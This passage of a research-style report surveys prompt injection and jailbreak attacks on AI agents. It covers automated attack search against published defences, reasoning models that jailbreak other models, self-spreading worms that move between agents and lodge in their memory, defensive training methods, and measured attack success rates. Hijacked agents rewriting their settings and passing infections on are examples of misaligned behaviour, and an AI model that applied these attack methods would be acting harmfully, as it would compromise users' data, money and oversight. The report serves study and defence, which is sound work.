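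Companies can also respond quickly once they learn of an attack, partly because many customers share one model. OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent against newly discovered attacks and gave the new version to every user, whereas a company that learns of a new phishing trick has to warn its employees and hope they remember. Even a quick response doesn't help the first victims, though, and an attack that hits thousands of agents in an hour may be over before anyone responds. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that looking for attacks this way catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow, and doubted that AI browsers were yet worth the risk for everyday users.

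### Where the two views part

People who expect attacks to block agents and people who expect agents to spread anyway mostly agree about how the attacks work. They disagree about these questions:

1. Can attackers automate their work, and can an attack pass from one agent to another? Either would raise *q*, and the second would make losses arrive together.
2. How low is *p* for current models when the attacker keeps trying?
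3. Can detectors catch attacks without flagging so much harmless content that *V* collapses?
4. Can developers restrict what an agent reads and whose instructions it follows, and still let it do tasks that depend on outside text?
5. How far can limits on an agent's actions reduce *L* before the agent stops being useful?
6. Are buyers actually holding back, and how much harm have real attacks done?
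7. Can governments, insurers and AI companies reduce the losses, or make the companies that deploy agents pay for them?

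## Whether attacks can be automated and passed between agents

Attackers can already use software to do much of the work of finding an attack, and researchers have made hostile instructions spread from one agent to the next in the laboratory. It is less clear whether automation helps attackers more than developers, or whether attacks would spread as easily among agents in ordinary use.

### How automated attack search works

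To search for attacks automatically, a program writes hostile text, tests it on the target, scores how close the result came to the attacker's goal, and uses the score to revise the text. It repeats this until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The search goes faster when the score is informative. For example, a score showing that the agent started looking for the right file and then stopped is much more useful for revising the text than one showing only that the attempt failed.

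Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used this loop against 12 published defences. They describe four families of method:

- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would make the desired output more likely. They need access to those internals, and they are still unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.
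- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work.
- **Search methods** keep a pool of attempts and have a language model write variations on the best ones.
- **People** do much the same by trial and error.

For most of the 12 defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Spotlighting, which marks out the trusted text in a prompt, held the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks to as little as 1%, but the search method beat it more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

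Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker but isn't essential. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented this work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It is strong evidence that developers should not trust a defence that has been tested only against static attacks. It is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the researchers deliberately put no limit on computing power and gave the search each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. They also think detectors are useful against unsophisticated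 attackers. A detector's performance also depends on the model behind it, which may partly explain why *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks did far worse against PIGuard, though the attacker was also different.

### Whether people are still better attackers

In 2025 people were still ahead of automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest, which Schulhoff helped to organise, and its more than 500 participants together beat every scenario. On a subset of directly comparable scenarios, the search method succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. But this compared one program with a crowd, because a scenario counted as beaten if any participant beat it.

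The programs have improved a lot since then. In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker it had built to test its Atlas browser agent and trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, which showed how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. It then revised the draft and tried again. This is how it found the attack that made Atlas send the resignation letter. It could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

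*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model by self-play, in which an attacking model and a group of defending models learn by competing. The attacker earns a reward for hijacking a defender, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weakness. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

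OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human contestants on scenarios from a public red-teaming contest held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. GPT-5.5 did better when it could practise on the target, but GPT-Red still succeeded in far more scenarios.

So people no longer have a clear lead, at least when somebody has already chosen the scenario and goal. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-5.1 was a fairly easy target, because OpenAI had not trained it against strong automated attackers. A fairer test would give people and GPT-Red the same access to the same new model.

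GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a working system, the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, make the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three. The stakes were low, but a criminal could also practise on a copy before attacking the real system.

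### Whether developers or outsiders gain more

Automation may not save attackers much money on each attack. For *Render Before Reading*, seven expert red teamers worked a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 attack strategies they submitted, 386 succeeded at least once, so each working strategy cost about $52. *SecPO*'s automated attacks on a specially trained model cost $34.90 per success. The comparison is loose because the targets were different, but it suggests that automation changes the cost of an attack less than it changes who can attack and at what scale. Anyone with a computer can run a copy of an attack program, at any hour and against many targets at once, without needing scarce experts.

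Such a program does not need inside access. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, built an attacker that needs no training and relies only on the target agent's visible behavior. With training included, each attempt took 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rival programs. It still succeeded in more than 70% of AgentDojo scenarios against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that researchers trained small attacking models, with only a billion parameters, that could jailbreak much larger ones.

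These tests favour the attacker. AutoPI was given the user's request and feedback on whether each attempt had worked. Damianakis and Psounis point out that real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk getting caught each time they fail. Attackers can reduce that risk by practising on their own copy of a commercial agent, although the copy won't have the victim's data, tools or instructions.

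Developers have advantages of their own. OpenAI's in-house attackers can read its models' private reasoning, and few outsiders could afford a training run on the scale of GPT-Red. Developers can also retrain their models on the attacks they find. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate against it fell below 4%. The human attacks from the 2025 contest stopped working altogether, but people who could adapt to the new model might still find others.

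Developers have to look for every vulnerability, but an attack program rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever worked before. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment called ASPIRE, in which a search that kept refining successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5%, compared with 40.0% for one that kept exploring. But the refining search found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities and the exploring search found 81, so a developer who judged them by success rate would have picked the one that missed most of the vulnerabilities.

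Training a model on too narrow a set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. In another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after researchers added attacks built on just two templates to a model's training. When Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the results of tool calls, early versions similarly became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user had pasted in.

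On this evidence, automation probably favours the largest developers over outside attackers, as long as the developers search broadly for attacks and keep retraining their models. It helps smaller companies much less. A company that runs an open-weight model may lack the computing power and staff to do this, and attackers can download the same model and study its internals.

### Models that jailbreak other models

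Outsiders can also get ordinary commercial models to carry out attacks. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Nature Communications, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before they answer. They told each one to jailbreak nine other models through conversation, using 70 harmful requests. The attacker had ten turns with each target and no human help.

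The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got a top-rated harmful answer from at least one target. This is not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got such an answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%, largely because it repeatedly revealed its goal to them. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer for 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.86%, or two of the 70.

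The persuasion seems to have produced the harmful answers, since the targets rarely gave them when the researchers made the same requests directly. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason privately in this way, was a poor attacker and got the top harm score in only four of 900 replies.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking is now cheap and accessible to non-experts, but their own results make this less certain. They refined the attacking models' instructions through extensive testing and did not publish them. An attacking model given only a brief order to jailbreak did not seem able to succeed. Adding a fixed safety reminder to each message cut DeepSeek-R1's successes to five of 900 replies, though the researchers did not measure whether the reminder made the targets less helpful. The AI judges that scored the answers agreed closely with the researchers on a sample of 100, but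 nobody checked whether all of the harmful instructions would work in practice.

The models are also old, and the study covers jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. An attacker in a conversation can respond to each refusal, while someone who plants text on a web page usually has to get it right in advance. The most transferable part is the researchers' warning of "alignment regression", in which newer models may get better at breaking the safeguards of older ones. A model that a company keeps in service for years will probably become easier to attack.

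### How an attack passes between agents

Suppose a company has a research agent that reads websites and a payments agent that reads only the research agent's reports. If a website gets the research agent to include a hostile instruction in its report, the instruction reaches the payments agent as if it came from another of the company's agents. The report is therefore untrusted content, even though it came from inside the company.

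The lethal trifecta can therefore arise across a group of agents even when no single agent has all three properties. One agent may read untrusted content while another holds private data and a third can send messages. A company that checks its agents one at a time could miss this.

Agents often fail to distinguish other agents' messages from their owners' instructions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this in *AgentWorm*, a study of the personal agent OpenClaw, where agents acted on both. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) showed that an agent with few permissions could pass a hostile request to one with more, which then carried it out. This didn't require breaking any access rule, because the second agent had permission to do what it did.

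Stored memory makes this worse because an attack can outlast the conversation it arrived in. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of persistence. In the weaker form, the hostile text sits in an email or document and takes effect only when the agent retrieves it. In the stronger form, the text gets into the agent's long-term memory, which the software adds to every later prompt, so the agent can stay hijacked even when the user starts a new conversation about something else.

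### The stages of an attack

Brodt and colleagues, who include Schneier, argue that attacks on agents have come to resemble malware, and call them "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** hostile text gets into the model's prompt.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do something that it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the hijacked model looks for files, tools and other agents that it can reach.
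4. **Persistence:** the hostile text lodges in stored data or memory.
5. **Command and control:** the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, users or applications.
7. **Action on objective:** the agent steals the data, sends the money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

An attack can skip some stages. For example, it can skip the jailbreak if the hostile request looks like an ordinary task. In one demonstration, a five-stage attack on Google Assistant needed only a calendar invitation to operate smart-home devices and spy on the user through Zoom.

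The researchers applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 involved four or more stages, but none involved all seven. Lateral movement appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Only two of the 36 gave the attacker continuing control through prompts alone.

These counts show that attacks have become more elaborate, but they don't measure how common such attacks are. The researchers chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by people looking for impressive new attacks. "Lateral movement" is also a broad category. In three of the eight recent cases, the attack used the agent's own permissions to reach other software or services, but did not pass to another agent.

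### Prompts that spread themselves

A self-spreading prompt gets an agent to do the attacker's work and pass the prompt on. Brodt and colleagues describe two examples from 2024. Morris II, in March, targeted email assistants. The hostile email stayed in the victim's mailbox, and when the assistant later used that email to write a message, it copied the hostile text into the message. Prompt Infection, a demonstration in October, spread through a group of cooperating agents. Zhang and colleagues object that Morris II used simplified email assistants and never gained lasting control over the agent itself.

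Their own worm ran on unmodified OpenClaw software in a closed network. They counted a trial as a success only if the victim changed its own settings, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and then passed the infection on during ordinary conversation. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The worm succeeded most often, 82% of the time, when it arrived in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace.

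The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent ever removed the hostile text. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three attempts. Some agents refused to carry out the attacker's command but still passed the infection on, so an owner who looked only for harmful actions could miss the infection.

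When agents passed on the worm as a link or an add-on, its contents stayed the same, and the average chain reached more than four of a possible five agents. When agents had to repeat the instructions in their own words, the average fell to three. The wording grew vaguer and less commanding at each step, until an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer. Zha and Wang built software to find wordings that survive such summarising. Their worm crossed three agent platforms without platform-specific changes, but they have withheld most of the measurements while the developers fix the flaws.

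To estimate what might happen outside the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from epidemiology. Each infected agent meets *k* others per cycle and infects each with probability *s*, while owners clean up a fraction *γ* of infected agents. The share of agents infected in the long run is then

1 − [−ln(1 − *γ*)] / ln(1 + *ks*)

With five meetings per cycle and owners cleaning up 5% of infected agents each cycle, about 95% of agents would end up infected even if all of them ran Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. If owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each cycle, 37% of agents would still end up infected.

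By the same formula, the worm dies out if *ks* is less than *γ*/(1 − *γ*). With five meetings per cycle, the chance of infection per meeting would have to be below about 1% if owners clean up 5% of agents each cycle, but only below 20% if they clean up half. Faster clean-up can therefore stop the worm even when agents are easier to infect.

The projection is close to a worst case, since it assumes that every agent runs the same model and meets the same number of others. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the researchers infected the first agent themselves. OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs an agent's actions in an isolated environment, stopped the worm completely. But Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had the sandbox switched on. Zha and Wang propose a different defence, which breaks the sequence in which hostile text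 enters memory, returns to the model's prompt and triggers a high-stakes action. They prove that this prevents lasting spread through stored files, provided that the software correctly tracks which text came from outside.

The worms therefore depend on settings that owners can change. This helps a company that manages its own agents carefully, but it helps less if they exchange messages with customers' and suppliers' agents, because the company can't control those agents' settings.

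### What high-stakes powers change

Attackers have a break-even condition too. An attack pays when

*n* × *p* × *G* > *C*

where *n* is the number of agents that encounter it, *p* is the chance that it succeeds against each, *G* is the attacker's gain from each success and *C* is the cost of preparing it. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to prepare and succeeds 1% of the time. If each success brings in $10, it has to reach more than 200,000 agents to be profitable. If each success brings in $50,000, because the agents can approve large payments, it has to reach only a little over 40.

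Automation lowers *C*. If it lowered *C* to $200, the attacker in the second case would profit on average from a single target, and could afford to tailor the attack to it. High-stakes agents may therefore face attacks written specifically for them. People could not predict such attacks from a list of known attacks or from the experience of low-stakes users.

When attacks spread between agents, *n* rises, and attackers can also reach agents that have no direct contact with the outside world. Companies will probably keep their most powerful agents away from web pages and strangers' emails, but those agents will still need information, and much of it will come from other agents.

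Speed matters most when losses can't be reversed. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent rewrote its own settings within 25 seconds of the first hostile message and had begun infecting the next agent within two minutes of that message. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that instead uses an AI agent to break into computers through ordinary software flaws. Its attempts often failed, but its copies kept trying difficult machines until an attack worked. At such speeds, only a safeguard already in place, such as a payment limit or a required delay, can block or delay a harmful action.

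### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the cost of finding a working attack on each new generation of models, using the best attacking program available to outsiders at the time. If this cost rises faster than the value of what agents control, defenders are gaining on attackers. GPT-Red's falling success rate suggests that they are, but OpenAI trained the defending model on attacks from the same program. A better test would use an independent attacking program that the developer had never trained against, especially if skilled people who know how the defences work also attacked the model.

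Researchers would also need to take attacks prepared on a copy of a system, try them on the live system with its usual monitoring, and count how many attempts an attacker gets before somebody notices. If attackers get only a few attempts, cheap automated search is much less of a threat than laboratory success rates imply.

Predicting how attacks spread still requires measuring *s* and *γ* in a realistic network, where agents run different models, use the settings their owners choose, and exchange messages only when their work requires it. Owners could measure *γ* by planting a harmless self-copying message among their own agents and timing how long their staff take to remove every copy.

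## How often attacks succeed against current models

The most resistant current models withstand the great majority of attacks, even without detectors or limits on their tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 without these protections in July 2026, between 0.2% and 4.3% of attempts succeeded, depending on the kind of work. Many other models do much worse, and so did Claude models only a few months older. But these rates are averages. In a few situations Opus 5 fails almost half the time, and attackers can look for those situations.

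### How training makes a model more resistant

Most training against prompt injection teaches a model to follow instructions in the trusted parts of its prompt and to treat the rest as data. The recipe behind MetaSecAlign, the model that Nasr and colleagues' attacks beat 96% of the time, is typical. Developers take an ordinary task, such as a question about a document, and insert an unrelated instruction into the document. They then give the model two possible answers. The good answer does what the user asked, and the bad one does what the inserted instruction asked. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, by minimising

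−log *σ*(*β* × [log(*π*(good | *x*) / *π*₀(good | *x*)) − log(*π*(bad | *x*) / *π*₀(bad | *x*))])

Here *x* is the prompt that contains the injection, *π* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how close the trained model must stay to the original.

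Developers include the original model in the formula to protect the new model's other abilities. But as *SecPO* points out, the original model is easy to hijack, so the formula also keeps the new model close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove. An ideal model would respond to a prompt containing an injection exactly as the original model responds to the same prompt without it. Nobody has such a model, but the developers wrote the injections, so they can remove them and see how the original model responds. *SecPO* therefore calculates *π*₀ from the clean prompt and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. In effect, the new model learns most from the examples where the injection most swayed the original model.

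*SecPO* also uses adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks designed to beat its current version. An automated search like those in the previous section generates the injections, and the model trains on the best of 240 attempts. OpenAI's self-play with GPT-Red uses the same principle at a far larger scale.

The combination worked well on Qwen3.6-27B. With 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, the search attack from Nasr and colleagues succeeded at least once in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against MetaSecAlign. The researchers found no noticeable loss of utility on nine benchmarks covering tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics. They also published the attacks they generated, and training on these cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. Smaller companies can therefore get some of the benefit without paying for the search.

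The result has two limits. The researchers mostly tested attackers who could not see the model's internals, but they published the model, so anyone can study it. They argue that attacks based on the internals produce gibberish that a simple filter would catch. They also assume that software labels which text the model should trust, and that the model never needs to follow an instruction in untrusted text. An agent that has to work through a list of requests in a customer's email doesn't fit the second assumption.

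*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model reads untrusted text. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Some heads help the model follow instructions, while others do jobs such as copying. The method gives each head a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text. Training can set the gates so that an instruction-following head's attention to untrusted text is multiplied by 0.1, while other heads process that text normally. For gpt-oss-20b, this required training only 18,432 numbers, compared with 38 million for SecAlign, the method used to train MetaSecAlign.

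The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models to carry out attacks. The table gives the strongest attacker's success rate in each case, on goals not used in the attackers' training.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

A static list of attacks on the same benchmark had a 0% success rate against gpt-oss-20b, even with no defence, so a buyer relying on that test would have thought the model was safe.

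The gates make role labels directly affect the model's computation, which addresses the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured, but they don't guarantee security. An attacker with access to the model's internals still reached a 50% success rate, using about three times as much computing power as it needed against the undefended model. The 10% figure may also be too low. An attacker trained directly against the gated model reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much, so a better-trained attacker might succeed more often.

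### What the training costs

Security training can damage a model in ways that the usual tests miss. Shilov and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign kept its scores when they gave it each question without examples. When they put one worked example before each question in a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 93.7% to 2.0%. The model scored 93.2% with the attention gates. They suspect that SecAlign's training examples were so uniform that the model learned habits specific to their format. A claim that security training does not reduce performance therefore depends heavily on which formats the researchers tested.

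Training can also make a model ignore text it should use. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email that contains the sentence "Please send me the invoice by Friday." The model should translate the sentence without obeying it. If it leaves the sentence out, it still passes an ordinary security test.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes these outcomes. In one task, the user asks for a list of the universities in a document, and the researchers insert a question asking which state another university is in. A model that obeys the inserted text names the state. A model that treats the text as data adds the university to the list, and one that ignores the text does neither. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which the model doesn't ignore it.

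Across 1,168 examples and 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, no combination did well on both measures:

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

Larger Claude models were more secure than smaller ones but ignored more text. High reasoning effort helped more than model size, raising security by an average of 12.6 points and lowering fidelity by only 0.9.

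These security scores are weak evidence about theft or fraud. The inserted text was mostly harmless questions, and a model that answers one about geography may still refuse to send someone's tax documents to a stranger. The researchers also didn't adapt the text to each model. The fidelity scores are more informative because business documents contain many sentences that look like instructions.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. In this benchmark, SecAlign cut Llama 3.3 70B's hijacks by 51.5 points and raised the share of ignored passages by 25.5 points. If every instruction-like passage were an attack, SecAlign would be worth using as long as a hijack was at least half as harmful as ignoring a passage. If only one in 1,000 were an attack, a hijack would have to be about 500 times as harmful. That is plausible for an agent that makes payments, but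 much less so for one that translates letters.

### Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives unusually detailed results for the model without the extra detectors that protect Anthropic's products. These results matter because a company that builds its own agent may not have those detectors.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark builds on a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan and its partners selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

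| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Attackers therefore succeeded more often with one attempt against Sol than with fifteen against Opus 5. Anthropic published the comparison, but it doesn't seem to have favoured its own model, since it tested Claude without added safeguards and the other companies' models through public services that may have had some. The attacks were static, so the benchmark doesn't show how often people would succeed if they adapted their attacks to Opus 5's responses.

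Anthropic's other tests used stronger attackers. In the tests of coding and computer use, where the model clicks and types on a screen, Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario. The browsing tests used attacks by professional red teamers, with ten attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the models could reason before acting.

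| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |

Opus 5 achieved the perfect browser result mentioned earlier with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. Even without them, it was far more resistant to attacks than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released two months before.

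A model's resistance to attacks in one kind of work doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in coding, but attackers hijacked it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5, the least capable of these models overall, was the most resistant in the browser. Reasoning doesn't help consistently either. With reasoning, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

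Newer models aren't always more resistant to attacks than the ones they replace. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, succeeded in 5.9% of browser attempts. The rate for Mythos 5 was about five times as high on what appears to be the same set of 129 environments. Upgrading an agent to a more capable model could therefore make it easier to hijack, so companies should test it again before giving it the same powers.

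Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have kept Opus 5's gains. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for two other September models, reports that they also resist indirect prompt injection better than before.

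Attack success rates have also clearly fallen over a longer period. Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark from a 2025 contest in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. By June 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished between them.

### Why repeated attempts succeed less often than expected

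The earlier formula for *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, the late-2025 predecessor of Opus 5, show that this assumption can be far from true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark for one, ten and a hundred attempts.

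| Attempts | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap most likely arises because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The chance of at least one success is 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10), or about 34%, in ten attempts and just under 63% in a hundred. This invented split reproduces all three measurements almost exactly. Real scenarios probably vary more gradually in difficulty, and attacks may also resemble one another. In both cases, a failed attempt is a sign that later ones will fail too.

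Opus 4.6 also did better than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reports that in a computer-use test, a single attack on it succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success would have been practically certain.

For a buyer who knows only the average success rate, the formula overstates the average chance of a break-in when scenarios differ and the attacker doesn't learn between attempts. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and the formula can badly understate the risk to a particular buyer.

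For example, in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts. In the browser test, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. Across those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have been spread over about 40 scenarios.

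So a company needs to know whether its agent is doing one of the vulnerable tasks. If a developer finds that attacks work in 11 of 129 situations, it can try to fix those situations or keep agents out of them. That would be much harder if every task carried the same small risk. But a task that resisted the tested attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

### How often jailbreaks work

Models sometimes comply with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Anthropic gave Opus 5 each of 61 malicious requests ten times in Claude Code, including requests for malware and tools for secretly monitoring people. Without added safeguards, the model refused 89% of the time. In a separate test with computer-use tools, it refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks. Of the models Anthropic compared in agent settings, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often, but it was also the most willing to help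 with legitimate security work.

A model's standing instructions can greatly affect how often it gives harmful answers. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its model Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without standing instructions and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat product. The lower figure probably overstates the danger, because Anthropic graded strictly. Many of the failures were answers about illegal drugs that discouraged use but still gave practical details. The model wrongly refused only 0.34% of harmless requests with the instructions and none without them.

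Deliberate attacks on Fable 5.1 with its safeguards running mostly failed. Anthropic hired several outside companies to try to get help with hacking:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and found no jailbreak that worked across tasks.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon.
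- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or borderline questions in conversation, and got useful answers to two of the borderline ones.

Trajectory Labs came closest by never revealing its goal. It split an attack into small requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. In four sessions it produced a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. No safeguard that judges each request separately can fully prevent this, because each request is legitimate. Blocking all such requests would also stop programmers who make them for good reasons.

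These results suggest that the best-protected models are now quite hard to jailbreak for hacking. They are much weaker evidence about jailbreaks on other subjects or of models with weaker protection. Anthropic doesn't expect its defences to be perfect, but it had found no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective across many tasks, and lets attackers do much more than they already could. Less serious jailbreaks can still be costly for a company that offers an agent to the public. For example, a customer might talk a shop's agent into an unauthorised discount, which doesn't require getting the model to help with hacking.

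### How well the tests represent real attacks

The tests are harsher than real use in some ways. Anthropic let its attackers practise on the exact test scenarios and make up to 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely have either advantage. Anthropic also picked browser scenarios in which the model was certain to see the attack, whereas in real use the model might never open the page containing it.

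In other ways the tests are too weak. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with the coding attacker that Gray Swan had optimised against older models. An attacker optimised against Opus 5 itself would probably have found more weaknesses. Earlier Anthropic cards also included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly for rewards. The Opus 5 card doesn't include one because the bounty was not ready when Anthropic published the card.

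Real attackers also choose which task to exploit, whereas the average over 40 scenarios describes an attacker who picks one at random. A criminal who can practise on a copy of the agent will try many tasks and use the one that works. The criminal can then send the same attack to thousands of users (see the previous section), so users as a group aren't safe even if the criminal gets only one attempt at each.

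A success rate of zero may mean that the attack was weak. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.6 in a coding test failed in February 2026. In the July card, the success rate against the newer Opus 4.8 was 7.03%. It seems at least as likely that the attacks had improved as that the newer model was easier to hijack.

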